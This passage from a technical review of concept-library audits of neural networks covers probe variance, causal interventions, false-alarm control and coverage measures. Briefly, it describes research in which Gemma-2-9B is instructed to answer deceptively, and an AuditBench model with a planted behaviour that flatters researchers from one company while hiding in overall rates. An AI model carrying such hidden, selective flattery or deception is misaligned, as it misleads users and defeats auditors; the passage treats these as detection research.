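where Σ is the covariance matrix of the random examples' activations and tr(Σ) is the sum of the variances along each axis. Doubling N halves the variance, and halving the typical error takes four times as many negatives. Logistic regression follows the same 1/N rule when N is large. The experiments confirmed it for images, tables, text, and models that combine images and text. In a test on tabular data, the difference of means gave the most stable direction for a given amount of computing time.

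TCAV scores don't always become more stable in this way. For each picture, the score counts only whether a small step towards the concept raises the output, not by how much. Suppose "striped" has no effect on the network's answer for a particular picture. The estimated effect falls slightly above or below zero, so the picture counts as a "yes" half the time, however small the error is. The variance of this yes-or-no result stays at 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Averaging over many such pictures may not help, because they all use the same CAV and their errors can be correlated.

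There are two proposed remedies. Wenkmann and Garreau recommend dividing the negatives among s separate runs and averaging the scores, which divides the variance by s. Ten runs would reduce 0.25 to 0.025. Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026), in *α-TCAV*, object that each run then has fewer examples and a noisier CAV. They use all the examples for one CAV and replace each yes-or-no vote with

Φ(κS / τ),

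where S is the estimated effect, τ is its standard error, Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and κ sets how decisive the votes are. With κ = 1, an effect of zero counts as 0.5, and one that is twice its standard error counts as 0.98. Under their assumptions, this is the probability that the concept really raises the output.

Choosing κ involves a trade-off. With κ = 1, the score for a concept with no effect has a variance of 1/12 (about 0.083), which is lower than for a single ordinary run but higher than for an average of ten. With κ = 1/√(s − 1), the expected score equals the average of s ordinary runs, and the variance for a concept with no effect is about a third lower than that average's. This lower-variance setting seems preferable for an audit that ranks thousands of concepts.

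A direction can be stable and still be wrong, because repeating the training with new negatives doesn't change the positives. If the horses in the positive images all stand on grass, every run will produce the same error. Repetition also takes a lot of computation for a large library. With 500 runs for each of Atlas's 33,732 concepts, an auditor would have to fit almost 17 million CAVs per layer.

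### Information that the model has but doesn't use

A probe can read information that the model doesn't rely on, because the auditor trains the probe and its weights aren't part of the model. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out that the model's later layers have their own weights, which may not use the direction the probe found.

Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, showed the difference in a network trained to count black shapes on a grid. The network keeps separate activations for each patch of the picture and for a summary token, which it uses to produce its answer. They copied activations from the network's run on one picture into its run on another and checked whether the count changed.

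| Activations | Could a probe read the count? | Did copying them change the answer? |
|---|---|---|
| Object patches, middle layers | Poorly | Yes |
| Object patches, final layers | Yes, over 90% accuracy | No |
| Summary token, middle layers | Yes, about 90% | No |
| Summary token, final layers | Yes | Yes |

In the middle layers, copying a single patch from a picture with two objects into a picture with one object could change the answer from 1 to 2. A weak probe result therefore doesn't prove that a layer is irrelevant. Huang and Chang studied one small network on an artificial task, so their experiment shows that such mismatches are possible but doesn't measure how common they are.

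The fitting method can also produce a direction that the model doesn't use. In *Pretty Linear Liars*, Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026) predicted people's birth years from the activations of Llama-2-7B. To test a direction, they copied the value along it from one person's activations to another's and checked whether the model's predicted decade of birth moved towards the first person's. They compared directions from an ordinary fit, from a fit with a penalty on large weights (ridge regression), and from training directly on the results of interventions.

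| Direction | Error in reading the birth year | Error after the intervention |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fit | 0.067 | 13.7 |
| Ridge regression | 0.251 | 7.1 |
| Trained on interventions | 0.689 | 6.4 |

The ordinary fit had the lowest error in reading the birth year, but intervening along its direction gave an error of 13.7, the same as not intervening. The reading errors were measured on the same 8,000 examples used for fitting, which favours the ordinary fit.

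The explanation lies in the weight that the fit gives to each principal component, a direction along which the activations vary independently of the others:

weight = covariance with the target / (variance + λ / n),

where n is the number of examples and λ is the strength of the penalty. Suppose one component has a variance of 1 and a covariance of 0.5 with the target, while another has a variance of 0.0001 and a covariance of 0.001, perhaps by chance. Without a penalty, their weights are 0.5 and 10, so the nearly constant component dominates. With λ / n = 1, they are 0.25 and 0.001.

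As the penalty grows, the direction approaches the covariance between the activations and the target. For a concept that is either present or absent, this is the same direction as the difference of means. This fits the earlier evidence that the difference of means is safer for claims about how the activations move. However, the strongest penalty wasn't the best in the experiments, and Emneby and colleagues recommend choosing the penalty strength by testing interventions.

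An intervention also needs controls. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) instructed Gemma-2-9B to answer true-or-false questions deceptively and studied a truth probe in the model. They removed three equally large sets of sparse autoencoder (SAE) features from the activations. One set mattered for both the probe and the model's answer, one mattered mainly for the probe, and one was random.

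Removing the shared features changed up to 27% of the answers, compared with 6% for the probe-only features and 1% for the random ones. The 27% came from removing 54 features, while removing 16 changed 13%. In five repetitions with 23 features, the averages were 10.5% for shared, 5.9% for probe-only and 1.0% for random features. The gap between shared and probe-only features was even smaller on statements that the researchers hadn't used to rank the features (12.2% versus 8.5%). The order was the same each time, but the probe-only features clearly had some effect.

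Tiwari and colleagues also checked that every output was still "True" or "False", because breaking the model would also change its answers. In one test, 86 of the 90 changed answers went from "True" to "False", so removing the features pushed the model towards answering "False" rather than making it more honest.

A failed intervention is harder to interpret. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* reports an example from BAGEL, a model that handles images and text. In one part of the model, probes could read information that interventions couldn't change selectively, even by removing several directions at once. The information seemed to be entangled with the model's general abilities. An audit report should therefore describe a failed intervention as "no effect found" rather than "not used".

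### False alarms across a whole library

A detector can pass every test and still be almost useless when it runs alongside thousands of others. Suppose each of Atlas's 33,732 detectors has a false-positive rate of 1%, meaning it raises a false alarm on 1% of passages without its concept. If a passage contains 10 of the concepts and the detectors find 9 of them, the detectors for the 33,722 absent concepts raise about 337 false alarms. Only 9 of the roughly 346 reports, or 2.6%, are correct.

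A stricter threshold reduces false alarms but misses more concepts. The table assumes that each detector's scores follow a normal distribution with the same spread whether the concept is present or absent.

| False-positive rate | False alarms per passage | Concepts caught, out of 10 | Correct reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 337 | 9.0 | 2.6% |
| 0.1% | 34 | 7.0 | 17% |
| 0.01% | 3.4 | 4.6 | 57% |
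| 0.001% | 0.3 | 2.6 | 88% |

These imaginary detectors have an AUROC of 0.995, much better than the 0.94 that the best methods averaged in AxBench. With an AUROC of 0.94 and a false-positive rate of 1%, the detectors would catch only 4 or 5 of the 10 concepts and raise just as many false alarms.

Auditors can also set the threshold for the whole list of results at once. For each detector, they calculate a p-value, the probability of a score at least as high as the one observed if the concept is absent. The Bonferroni correction divides the accepted risk by the number of tests. Keeping the chance of any false alarm in a passage below 5% would require each detection to have a p-value below 0.05 / 33,732, or about 0.0000015. A threshold this strict would miss most of the concepts in the passage.

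The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict because it limits the expected share of false alarms among the accepted results. It sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest k for which

p_k ≤ kq / m,

and accepts the first k results. Here q is the acceptable share of false alarms. With q = 10%, accepting ten results requires the tenth p-value to be at most 10 × 0.1 / 33,732, or about 0.00003. The guarantee holds if the tests are independent, and also under some kinds of positive correlation, but overlapping concepts may not meet these conditions exactly.

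Both methods need far more passages without the concept than most libraries have. An auditor needs almost 34,000 of them to estimate a p-value of 0.00003 directly from examples. Atlas's missing labels make correct detections look like false alarms, which matters a great deal at strict thresholds. If each passage contains 10 of the 33,732 concepts, the average concept occurs in 0.03% of passages, three times a false-positive rate of 0.01%.

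At a false-positive rate of 0.01%, a detector from the table would flag about eight of the 34,000 passages. For each concept, a person could check just those instead of reading every passage. The whole library would take about 270,000 judgements, or 750 hours at ten seconds each.

Claims about the whole model have the same problem. When Kim and colleagues tested their TCAV scores for significance, they corrected for only two hypotheses. At a 5% significance level, that correction would give a threshold of 2.5%, and about 843 of 33,732 concepts with no real effect would pass. Retraining with new negative examples doesn't solve this, because a meaningless set of positive examples can also have a consistent effect.

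The auditor can check directly for false results by testing 1,000 fake concepts, each a set of randomly chosen examples, in the same way as the real ones. If 10 of the fake concepts pass, about 1% of the real concepts, or up to 337, could pass by chance. If 2,000 real concepts pass, roughly 17% of those results may be false.

Comparing groups of passages is much easier than labelling a single passage. Suppose a concept occurs in 2% of 10,000 harmful answers and in none of 10,000 harmless ones. A detector that catches 90% of cases and has a false-positive rate of 1% flags about 278 harmful answers and 100 harmless ones. Chance would typically produce a difference of about 20, so a difference of 178 is convincing even after correcting for 33,732 tests. The comparison fails if the false-positive rate differs between the groups, for example because harmful answers are longer.

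### How many results a reader can use

Even a correct list of 2,000 concepts is too long to be useful. Ramaswamy and colleagues recruited 125 people online to test how many concepts readers can handle. Participants saw ten pictures, marked which of the listed concepts were present in each, and guessed which of four scenes the network had predicted. Each person received lists of 8, 16 or 32 concepts, or saw example pictures instead.

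| Explanation | Median time per picture | Concepts present that people recognised | Network's answer predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 17.4 seconds | 71.7% | 64.8% |
| 16 concepts | 27.5 seconds | 61.0% | 63.2% |
| 32 concepts | 46.2 seconds | 56.8% | 63.6% |
| 10 example pictures | 11.6 seconds | – | 60.0% |

For the concept lists, the last column shows the answer that followed from the concepts people had marked. With longer lists, people took more time and missed more concepts, and the predictions were no better. Example pictures did almost as well as the lists and took less time. The differences in the last column are small compared with the variation between participants.

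Ramaswamy and colleagues also asked participants to choose between simpler explanations and longer ones that accounted for more of the network's answers. Most participants (82%) preferred explanations with 8, 16 or 32 concepts, and only 6% chose 64. They therefore recommend using at most 32 concepts.

That number is only a rough guide for audit reports. Participants could choose only 4, 8, 16, 32 or 64 concepts, so we can't tell from the study whether 40 would be too many. Most also knew little about machine learning, and the researchers acknowledge that developers looking for faults may accept more complexity. Reading a report is also different from searching a picture for every item on a list. Still, nothing in the study suggests that people could use thousands of concepts at once.

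An auditor can shorten the list by first removing results that failed a test, then merging concepts whose detectors flag nearly the same passages. The auditor can then group the remaining concepts under broader headings. Atlas's subject hierarchy, which Monson and colleagues describe, has 20 main branches, few enough for an opening page. Each branch can show its strongest results and link to the rest. Results should be ranked by effect size rather than p-value, because a tiny effect can have a very small p-value in a large sample.

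The auditor should also report each result's error rate and a few examples, including mistakes. *Error-margin Analysis for Hidden Neuron Activation Labels* (2024) found that accepting neuron labels without checking them leads to many false positives, and proposed attaching an error margin to each label. The auditor should then measure the effects of the chosen concepts again on new passages. The 32 largest of the 33,732 effects are large partly by luck, so most of them will probably shrink.

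## Measuring what the library leaves out

Every test so far applies to a concept already in the library. An auditor also needs to know what the library is missing, because a report with no worrying findings may only mean that the library lacks a concept for the problem. Builders often report a coverage figure, but they can calculate it in at least four ways.

| Measured against | What the figure counts | What it misses |
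|---|---|---|
| A reference taxonomy | Headings with at least one concept | Anything the taxonomy itself lacks |
| Known targets | Things the audit should find that the library names | Problems nobody thought to put in the test |
| The model's units | Units that match a concept | Concepts spread over many units, and wrong matches |
| The model's predictions | How much of the output the concepts account for | Whether the names are right |

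### Against a reference taxonomy

The method that takes the least work is to compare the library with an existing classification and count the headings that have at least one concept. It needs only the concepts' names, so a builder can use it before collecting any examples. Atlas's concepts fall under about 2,600 of the 6,517 headings (40%) in the Library of Congress outline that Madsen and colleagues used.

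In this figure, a heading with one concept counts the same as a heading with several hundred. A builder could raise it to 100% by adding one concept to each of the roughly 3,900 empty headings, but most of those subjects would still be poorly covered. A low figure isn't necessarily a fault either, since an auditor of a medical model doesn't need concepts from naval history.

The taxonomy also has gaps. A scheme for classifying books has a category for banking law, but probably none for a chatbot that gives in to a user who is wrong. The measure is most useful when the taxonomy was written for a similar purpose, such as a hospital's list of diagnoses for an audit of a diagnostic model.

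### Against known targets

A more direct method is to list the concepts the audit should find and count how many are in the library. Gong, Huang and Wang (2026) did this on a large scale in *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs*. They separated failures caused by a concept missing from the library from those caused by the detector ranking a concept too low.

Gong and colleagues' test consists of 2,400 clozes, which are sentences with the last words missing. One describes the edge of an object whose gravity is so strong that light can't escape, and ends just before the name of that edge. The answer is "event horizon", but to produce it a model has to infer that the object is a black hole, a term that doesn't appear in the sentence. "Black hole" is therefore the target, and a method succeeds if it ranks the target among its ten best readings of the activations. The clozes have 2,113 different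 targets. Gong and colleagues ran the clozes on five open models with 8 to 70 billion parameters.

One of the methods, Template Lens, works much like a concept library. It stores a direction for each concept in a fixed list of 38,400 from WordNet. To compute the directions, Gong and colleagues generated 200 passages per concept that would naturally continue with the concept's name. They averaged the activations at the end of these passages, subtracted the average for all concepts, and corrected for the spread of the activations. This is close to the difference of means, with a correction like the one that fitting provides.

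Their own method, Concept Lens, has no stored list. It draws up candidates for each input as it goes:

1. An existing tool, called a lens, translates the activations into a ranked list of single tokens. For the cloze above, "black" ranks eighth.
2. The model being audited receives the cloze and one of these tokens, and completes the token into a concept, such as "black hole".
3. The software puts each candidate into a fixed text that ends with "The capital of France is Paris", and computes a direction from the activations at that ending.
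4. It compares each direction with the original activations and ranks the candidates together with the model's whole vocabulary.

In the first step, Gong and colleagues tried both J-lens and R-lens, a newer variant that reads early layers better. The table shows averages over the five models.

| Method | Target among the candidates | Target in the top ten | Top ten if the target is added |
|---|---|---|---|
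| Template Lens (stored list) | 25.7% | 21.7% | 74.0% |
| Concept Lens with J-lens | 43.5% | 36.6% | 89.0% |
| Concept Lens with R-lens | 61.7% | 54.5% | 89.9% |

The last column comes from a second test, in which Gong and colleagues added the right answer to every method's candidates. This rules out failures caused by missing candidates, so the remaining failures come from the scoring or from a model that never represented the target. With J-lens, Concept Lens put between 80.2% and 98.8% of the targets in the top ten, depending on the model. The range for Template Lens was 67.5% to 80.8%. Missing candidates were therefore the main problem for both methods, although the stored directions also scored less well.

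For a fixed list, the two causes can be separated exactly:

share in the top ten = share on the list × share of listed targets that reach the top ten

In Llama-3.1-8B, 25.7% of the targets were on the list, and Template Lens ranked 77.4% of those high enough, so it succeeded on 19.9% of all targets. Averaged over the five models, it failed on 78.3% of targets: 74.3% weren't on the list, and 4% were on the list but ranked too low. A builder with these results should add concepts first, before improving detectors.

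However, the added concepts may be harder to detect. Template Lens found about 84% of the targets already on its list, but the averages in the table imply that it found only about 70% of those added for the second test. The added concepts are rarer, since the list contains the most frequent ones.

### How far a longer list helps

The original version of Template Lens had 12,800 concepts, which would have covered 10.8% of the targets. Tripling the list to 38,400 raised coverage to 25.7%. The first 12,800 concepts added about 0.84 percentage points of coverage per thousand and the next 25,600 added about 0.58, so returns were falling. At 200 passages per concept, the longer list also requires about 7.7 million passages.

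Part of the gap comes from how names were matched. A target counted as covered only if the list contained the same name, ignoring differences such as capital letters, so "heart attack" would count as missing from a list that had only "myocardial infarction". In addition, about 38% of the clozes have a person, place or organisation as their target, and a dictionary is a poor source for many of those. A list that included names from Wikidata would probably have done better.

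Concept Lens avoids the fixed list, but part of its lead comes from the design of the test. The model reads the cloze before proposing candidates, and the cloze was written to point to the target. When Gong and colleagues left out the lens and let the models propose concepts from the text alone, the target was among the candidates for 43.0–70.6% of the clozes, compared with 43.0–75.5% with R-lens. For Qwen3.6-27B, leaving out the lens raised the figure from 43.0% to 61.7%. The advantage will probably be smaller when an auditor is looking for something the text doesn't hint at, such as a hidden motive.

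The ranking itself depends on the activations. The clozes come in pairs that ask the same kind of question about different targets. Gong and colleagues held the candidates fixed and found that 60.5–87.0% of the targets ranked in the top ten, depending on the model. When they swapped in the activations from the other cloze in the pair, this fell to 0.7–10.1%.

Coverage also changed with the wording of the task. Gong and colleagues rewrote 1,518 of the clozes in three other forms, with the same clues and answers, and ran Concept Lens with J-lens on three of the models. The share of targets that appeared among the candidates ranged from 35.7% to 49.3% in Llama-3.1-8B and from 2.8% to 14.0% in Qwen3-14B. A fixed list's coverage doesn't depend on the wording, so it is easier to compare between models.

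The scoring behind all of these figures is somewhat generous, because a target counts as found if it reaches the top ten in any of a wide range of middle layers. An auditor who reads a single layer would find fewer targets. A random ranking would still have succeeded less than 0.1% of the time in the main test, so luck doesn't explain the results.

The main weakness of known targets is that someone has to think of them in advance. Gong and colleagues sorted theirs into 13 subject categories, such as places, medicine and sport, with none specifically for tone, intentions or conduct. Their result is therefore weak evidence of how well either method would find flattery or deception. If the person who built the library also writes the targets, both will miss the same concepts. Targets from incident reports, or from people who haven't seen the library, are a better test.

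The test set can be small. With 100 targets and 25% coverage, the margin of error is about 8.5 percentage points, small enough to distinguish a library that covers a quarter of the targets from one that covers half.

### Against the model's units

An auditor can also start from the model and count how many of its units match a concept on the list. Network Dissection did this in 2017 and left a unit unlabelled if no concept passed the cut-off. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (Dreyer, Berend and colleagues, 2025) developed the idea into an audit that examines the unmatched units especially closely.

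SemanticLens needs no hand-made masks. For each neuron, the software collects the pictures that activate it most, usually 30, and crops them to the relevant part. It then converts the cropped pictures to vectors with a version of CLIP, a model that turns pictures and phrases into vectors in the same space, and averages them. The average represents what the neuron responds to, and the software can compare it with the vector for any phrase.

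The auditor writes two lists for each class the network can recognise. Valid concepts are those that should influence the decision, such as "curved horns" for an ox. Spurious concepts are those that shouldn't, such as "palm tree". Each neuron gets an alignment score for each list:

alignment = highest value of [similarity to the concept − similarity to an empty phrase]

The empty phrase serves as a baseline, because most pictures have some similarity to any text. Suppose a neuron's closest valid concept is "curved horns", with a similarity of 0.24, its closest spurious concept is "palm tree", with 0.17, and its similarity to the empty phrase is 0.20. Subtracting the baseline gives a valid score of 0.04 and a spurious score of −0.03, so the neuron counts as valid. If both scores are zero or below, the neuron matches neither list, and a person should look at its pictures.

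The software also estimates how much each neuron contributes to the class. These contributions can be very uneven. In ResNet50v2, an image classifier, a single neuron supplied up to 60.8% of the relevance for "ox" on a test image, so one unlabelled neuron there could matter more than a hundred labelled ones. The maximum in VGG-16, an older network, was 8.0%.

### What the unmatched units revealed

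Dreyer and colleagues used more than 50 phrases, such as "horns", "grazing" and "water buffalo", to label the neurons ResNet50v2 uses to recognise "ox". Some relevant neurons matched none of the phrases. The pictures for these neurons showed Indian people, palm trees and watermarks, all of which often appear in photographs of oxen. The same neurons also influenced other classes. The one for Indian people was highly relevant for "butcher shop" and "rickshaw", and the one for watermarks was relevant for "bulletproof vest".

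The researchers then added these concepts to the spurious list and tested whether they could mislead the network. They generated pictures without an ox that showed an Indian person, a palm tree or a cart. With only one of these, the network's "ox" score still separated real oxen from the generated pictures almost perfectly (an AUROC above 0.98). With all three, the AUROC fell to 0.91, and "ox" was among the network's top five predictions for more than half of the pictures. The original list had no name for two of these concepts, so an audit that skipped the unmatched neurons would have missed most of this fault.

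A wider audit covered 26 other classes, with a list of valid concepts for each. In every class, at least some of the relevant neurons responded to spurious or background features, such as snow for "shovel", a child for "screwdriver" and a Black person for "steel drum". The size of the problem is uncertain because the result depends on how complete the lists were. A neuron for a legitimate feature missing from its class's list would also have had a low score.

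The comparison can also start from the concepts and look for matching units. In ResNet50v2, no neuron matched the cattle breeds "Angus" or "Hereford". Dreyer and colleagues treat this as a gap in what the network has learned, but the network could also represent the breeds across several neurons. This search gives the share of concepts with a matching unit, but measuring what the library leaves out requires the share of units with a matching concept.

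### When a match is misleading

A large share of matched units can give false reassurance. A concept only has to be slightly closer to the neuron than an empty phrase is, so a vague match is enough. "Person" would match a neuron that responds only to people with dark skin, and the audit would miss the role of skin color, which matters more. A longer list also produces more accidental matches, because the score uses the best match among all the concepts.

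Conversely, an unmatched unit doesn't always mean the library has a gap. In VGG-16, many neurons had low scores on both lists because they responded to several unrelated things or to something very abstract, such as a silvery texture. Adding concepts helps only with the abstract ones. For language models, an auditor can apply the same measure to the features of a sparse autoencoder (SAE), and Dreyer and colleagues note that their method would work there too. The figure then covers only what the SAE has separated.

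A further limit shows up in Dreyer and colleagues' audit of a network that distinguishes melanoma, a skin cancer, from other skin conditions. Their lists included the signs that dermatologists look for, such as a ragged border, and known distractions, such as rulers and plasters. The neurons for red skin and for blue plasters counted strongly towards "not melanoma".

The researchers then removed the 40 neurons, out of 512 in the layer, that matched the distractions. Adding a reddish tint still reduced the accuracy for cases other than melanoma by over 20%. The audit had identified the right concepts, but the matched neurons accounted for only part of their effect. The other neurons probably carried some of the same information about red skin without matching that name. Only retraining the network on pictures with artificial distractions made it much less sensitive to them.

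### Against the model's predictions

For many audits, the most relevant question is how much of the model's output the named concepts can account for. Yeh and colleagues proposed a measure of this in 2020, in *On Completeness-Aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*. They replace a layer's activations with the concept scores alone, train a small network to turn those scores back into activations, and let the rest of the model finish the job. The completeness score compares the resulting accuracy with the model's own:

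completeness = (accuracy from concept scores − chance) / (model's accuracy − chance)

Suppose a model sorts pictures into ten classes with 90% accuracy, but its accuracy falls to 70% when it has only the concept scores. Chance accuracy is 10%, so completeness is (70 − 10) / (90 − 10) = 0.75. The shortfall of 0.25 could come from concepts missing from the library or from poor detectors for the concepts in it.

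A library with 33,000 concepts could reach a completeness of 1 for Llama-3-8B even if every name were wrong. The model's activations have 4,096 dimensions, so 4,096 random directions are almost certain to preserve all the information in a layer. The auditor can check for this problem by computing the score for as many random directions as the library has concepts. If the random directions score as well as the library, the score can't be used to judge the concepts. The score is more informative for small sets of concepts, or when the auditor allows only a few concepts per input.

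Madsen and colleagues made coverage of predictions a condition of their definition of an interpretable model. Its concepts must account for at least a chosen fraction of each prediction, and the model must report the rest openly as a residual. In Steerling-8B, the score for each possible next token is the sum of contributions from the named concepts, the unnamed ones that the model learned without labels, and the residual. The measure is

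concept contribution = (|named| + |unnamed|) / (|named| + |unnamed| + |residual|),

where the vertical bars mean that the sign is ignored.

In Steerling-8B, the average was 0.876. It had risen from 0.62 early in the main training run to 0.85 near the end. The average also tended to rise with computing power in the smaller models that Madsen and colleagues trained. Extrapolating from those models had predicted 0.915 or 0.844 for Steerling-8B, depending on the formula.

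The 0.876 figure includes the unnamed concepts, so it does not measure Atlas's coverage. Suppose the named concepts contribute 1 to a token's score, the unnamed ones 6 and the residual 1. The measure would be 7/8, or 0.875, although the named concepts account for only 1/8 of the total. An auditor would have to report the named concepts' share separately.

Ignoring the signs can also hide a large residual. If the named concepts contribute 5, the unnamed ones −4 and the residual 1, the token's score is 2. The residual is half of that score, but the measure still gives 9/10.

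The model's design also affects the figure. Madsen and colleagues could have raised it to exactly 1 by removing the residual, which would have forced everything through the two sets of concepts. They kept the residual because the model performed noticeably worse without it. Removing it wouldn't have named anything new, since the unnamed concepts could have absorbed what the residual carried.

None of this shows whether the names are correct, which Madsen and colleagues measured separately by having a language model judge how well each named concept matched the tokens it promotes most. Steerling-8B's concepts averaged 3.77 out of 5. An ordinary language model has no built-in division into concepts, so an auditor would have to estimate each concept's contribution, for example by removing its direction and measuring how the output changes.

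### Two libraries for the same audit

An invented example shows how far the measures can diverge. A bank uses a language model to score loan applications, and two teams build libraries for auditing it. Library A has 1,000 concepts from finance textbooks. Library B has 60 concepts about applicants and how lenders treat them, drawn from past complaints. A third team, which has seen neither library, lists ten faults that the audit should find, such as marking down applicants from one district. The auditor also has 200 SAE features from the model and an estimate of how much each contributes to the loan decisions.

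| Measure | Library A | Library B |
|---|---|---|
| Headings in a finance classification with at least one concept | 18 of 20 (90%) | 3 of 20 (15%) |
| Known faults that the library names | 2 of 10 (20%) | 8 of 10 (80%) |
| Features that match a concept | 120 of 200 (60%) | 20 of 200 (10%) |
| Share of the decision from matched features | 25% | 65% |

Library A looks better on the first and third rows. It covers most of the subjects that come up in applications, but those subjects have little influence on who gets a loan. The features it matches contribute an average of about 0.2% of the decision each, compared with more than 3% for Library B. B is clearly better for an audit of unfair lending, while A would suit an auditor who wants to know which financial topics the model distinguishes.

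If the two sets of features don't overlap, the libraries together match 140 features that supply 90% of the decision. The auditor can then inspect the other 60 in order of their contribution, largest first. Two of the ten known faults could still be missing from both lists, which the auditor has to check separately.

### What an audit report should state

A single percentage labelled "coverage" isn't enough. The report should give:

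- the reference list for each figure, who wrote it, and whether that person had seen the library
- the rule for counting a match, including whether synonyms count
- the number of known targets that are missing from the library, and separately the number that are on the list but that the detectors failed to find
- the share of units without a match, both as a plain count and weighted by their contribution to the outputs under audit
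- the shares of the prediction that come from named concepts, unnamed concepts and the residual, with the result for random directions as a comparison
- the names of the missed targets and examples from the most important unmatched units

For Library B, a short version could read: "The library has names for eight of the ten faults an independent team chose. It matches 20 of 200 features, and those 20 account for 65% of the loan decision. The other 35% comes from features we have not identified."

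## Finding what the library does not name

The main objection to a fixed library is that an audit can find nothing wrong with a model whose fault has no entry in the library. In *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*, Rager, Wendler and colleagues (2025) make this objection to AI audits in general, which mostly test for failures that people anticipated.

### Three ways to miss a fault

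In the simplest case, the concept has an ordinary name but nobody thought to list it. For example, Llama-3.1-8B often answers that 9.11 is greater than 9.9. In *Predictive Concept Decoders*, Huang, Choi and colleagues (2025) found date-related concepts among the most active for over 90% of such questions. They also cite earlier work in which suppressing date-related neurons corrected the errors. As dates, 9/11 does come after 9/9, but few people would list "dates" as a concept for auditing arithmetic.

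A fault can also lie in a combination of listed concepts. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes a model with a planted behaviour: it gives only positive feedback to researchers from one AI company, but treats everyone else normally. A library could contain both "praise" and "AI researcher" and still miss this. Suppose a model praises weak work in 20% of its replies to most users and 95% of its replies to these researchers, who make up 1% of users. The overall rate is 0.99 × 20% + 0.01 × 95% = 20.75%, which is close to the normal 20%.

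Testing every combination isn't practical, since Atlas's 33,732 concepts form about 569 million pairs. An auditor could instead choose 50 concepts about the user or the situation and test 200 behaviours against each, for a total of 10,000 pairs. Some combinations also involve the absence of a concept. *What is Missing?* (2026) describes neurons that respond to such absences, and an audit that tests only for presence can overlook them.

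In the hardest case, the model makes a distinction for which people have no word.

### The argument for new words

In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) start from the premise that people and machines divide the world into concepts differently. Some concepts belong only to people or only to machines, and even those that seem shared probably differ in detail. They recommend creating new words for machine concepts instead of using the closest human word.

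One of their examples is the "sentiment neuron", a unit in a language model whose activation corresponds fairly well to whether a text is positive or negative. The name encourages people to assume the unit judges sentiment as they do. Unit-first audits make this mistake more likely because they give each unit the closest name on the list. A separate name, such as "sentiment-M", reminds people that they still have to find out how the unit's judgments differ from their own.

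Hewitt and colleagues also answer several objections. They argue that superhuman systems will probably widen the gap between human and model concepts, contrary to the suggestion that larger models will close it. They also argue that even if existing words can describe everything, long descriptions are cumbersome and hard to combine. The word "houseboat", for example, depends on having the word "house".

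They accept, however, that any concept may have a long description in ordinary language. A library can use a whole paragraph as a definition, so if somebody can work out the description, a concept without a word can be added like any other missing entry.

### Evidence from chess and from invented words

The evidence for concepts that only machines have comes mainly from games. Hewitt and colleagues cite a move by the Go program AlphaGo that surprised experts, the 37th in its second game against the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. But AlphaGo searched through possible continuations, so the move could have come from that search rather than from an unfamiliar concept.

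Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) provide a better test in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*. They studied AlphaZero, which learned chess by playing against itself. They took positions where a stronger and a weaker version of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move, and searched the activations for directions linked to its plans. They kept a direction only if they could teach it to another AI system and activations from AlphaZero's games reconstructed it better than those from human games.

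Four grandmasters then attempted puzzles based on these concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and attempted new puzzles. The counts below follow from the published percentages and puzzle totals.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 16 |

The total rose from 13 of 52 to 24 of 52, although one player improved by only one puzzle. All four players saw the solutions, so there is no comparison group to show how much of the gain came from practice or easier puzzles.

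The concepts often combined familiar chess ideas in unusual ways. In one puzzle, White provokes a small pawn move that makes a later queen sacrifice work, and the grandmaster could explain in ordinary chess terms why White provokes it. The study is therefore better evidence that people overlook some combinations of familiar ideas than that some concepts are beyond human language.

Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, tested invented words in Gemma-3-4B, a small open language model. They added a new word to its vocabulary and adjusted only that word's vector until using the word in a request produced the intended behaviour. They then had Gemma describe the word and used the description in its place. Across seven concepts, including short answers and flattery, the new words produced 92% of the intended change on average and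 the descriptions produced 83%. Ordinary English worked nearly as well, but people had chosen all seven concepts, so the result may not hold for concepts that only a machine has.

The same study found that a model can use an ordinary word in a way people wouldn't expect. Gemma listed "lack" as a synonym for a new word that meant single-sentence answers. Asking Gemma for "a lack answer" cut its average reply from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The same request cut Gemini 2.5 Flash's median from 37 sentences to 4. Two models can thus share a meaning for a word that people don't expect, so people also need to check the names in a library.

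### Why a fixed list is still useful

The auditor decides what to look for when using a fixed list. For example, a bank that must not treat applicants differently by district needs a test for district, even if an open search does not suggest one.

With a list, an auditor can also compare two models, or one model before and after an update, by running the same concepts and examples on both. Reports based on the features of sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are harder to compare, because separate training runs can produce different features.

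A concept library also makes negative results clearer. An auditor can report that a test for age, with a known error rate, found no effect. If an open search finds nothing about age, the auditor can't tell whether age has no effect or the search missed it. But if the library is published, a developer can train a model against it.

### Searching without a list

In *Position*, Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) argue that SAEs are more useful for discovering concepts than for testing known ones. They cite a study with 113 classification tasks, such as recognising the names of basketball players. Classifiers that used SAE features did no better than those that used the model's activations directly. This makes sense because an SAE's reconstruction loses some of the information in the activations.

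For discovery, an SAE supplies thousands of specific candidates, and the auditor can select those that predict an outcome. In another study that Peng and colleagues cite, researchers applied this method to human ratings of chatbot answers. They found that raters often preferred toxic answers and tended to reject those that emphasised environmental sustainability.

Peng and colleagues call a concept "unknown" when the researcher didn't know in advance that it mattered. The concept itself may be as familiar as "surprise", so their argument supports SAEs mainly as a way to find ordinary concepts that somebody left off the list.

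An unreliable feature does less harm when the auditor uses it to discover concepts than when they use it to detect them. Once the auditor has found a concept through the feature, they can label texts for it directly and stop using the feature. But an SAE can still miss a concept the auditor wants, for example because of feature splitting.

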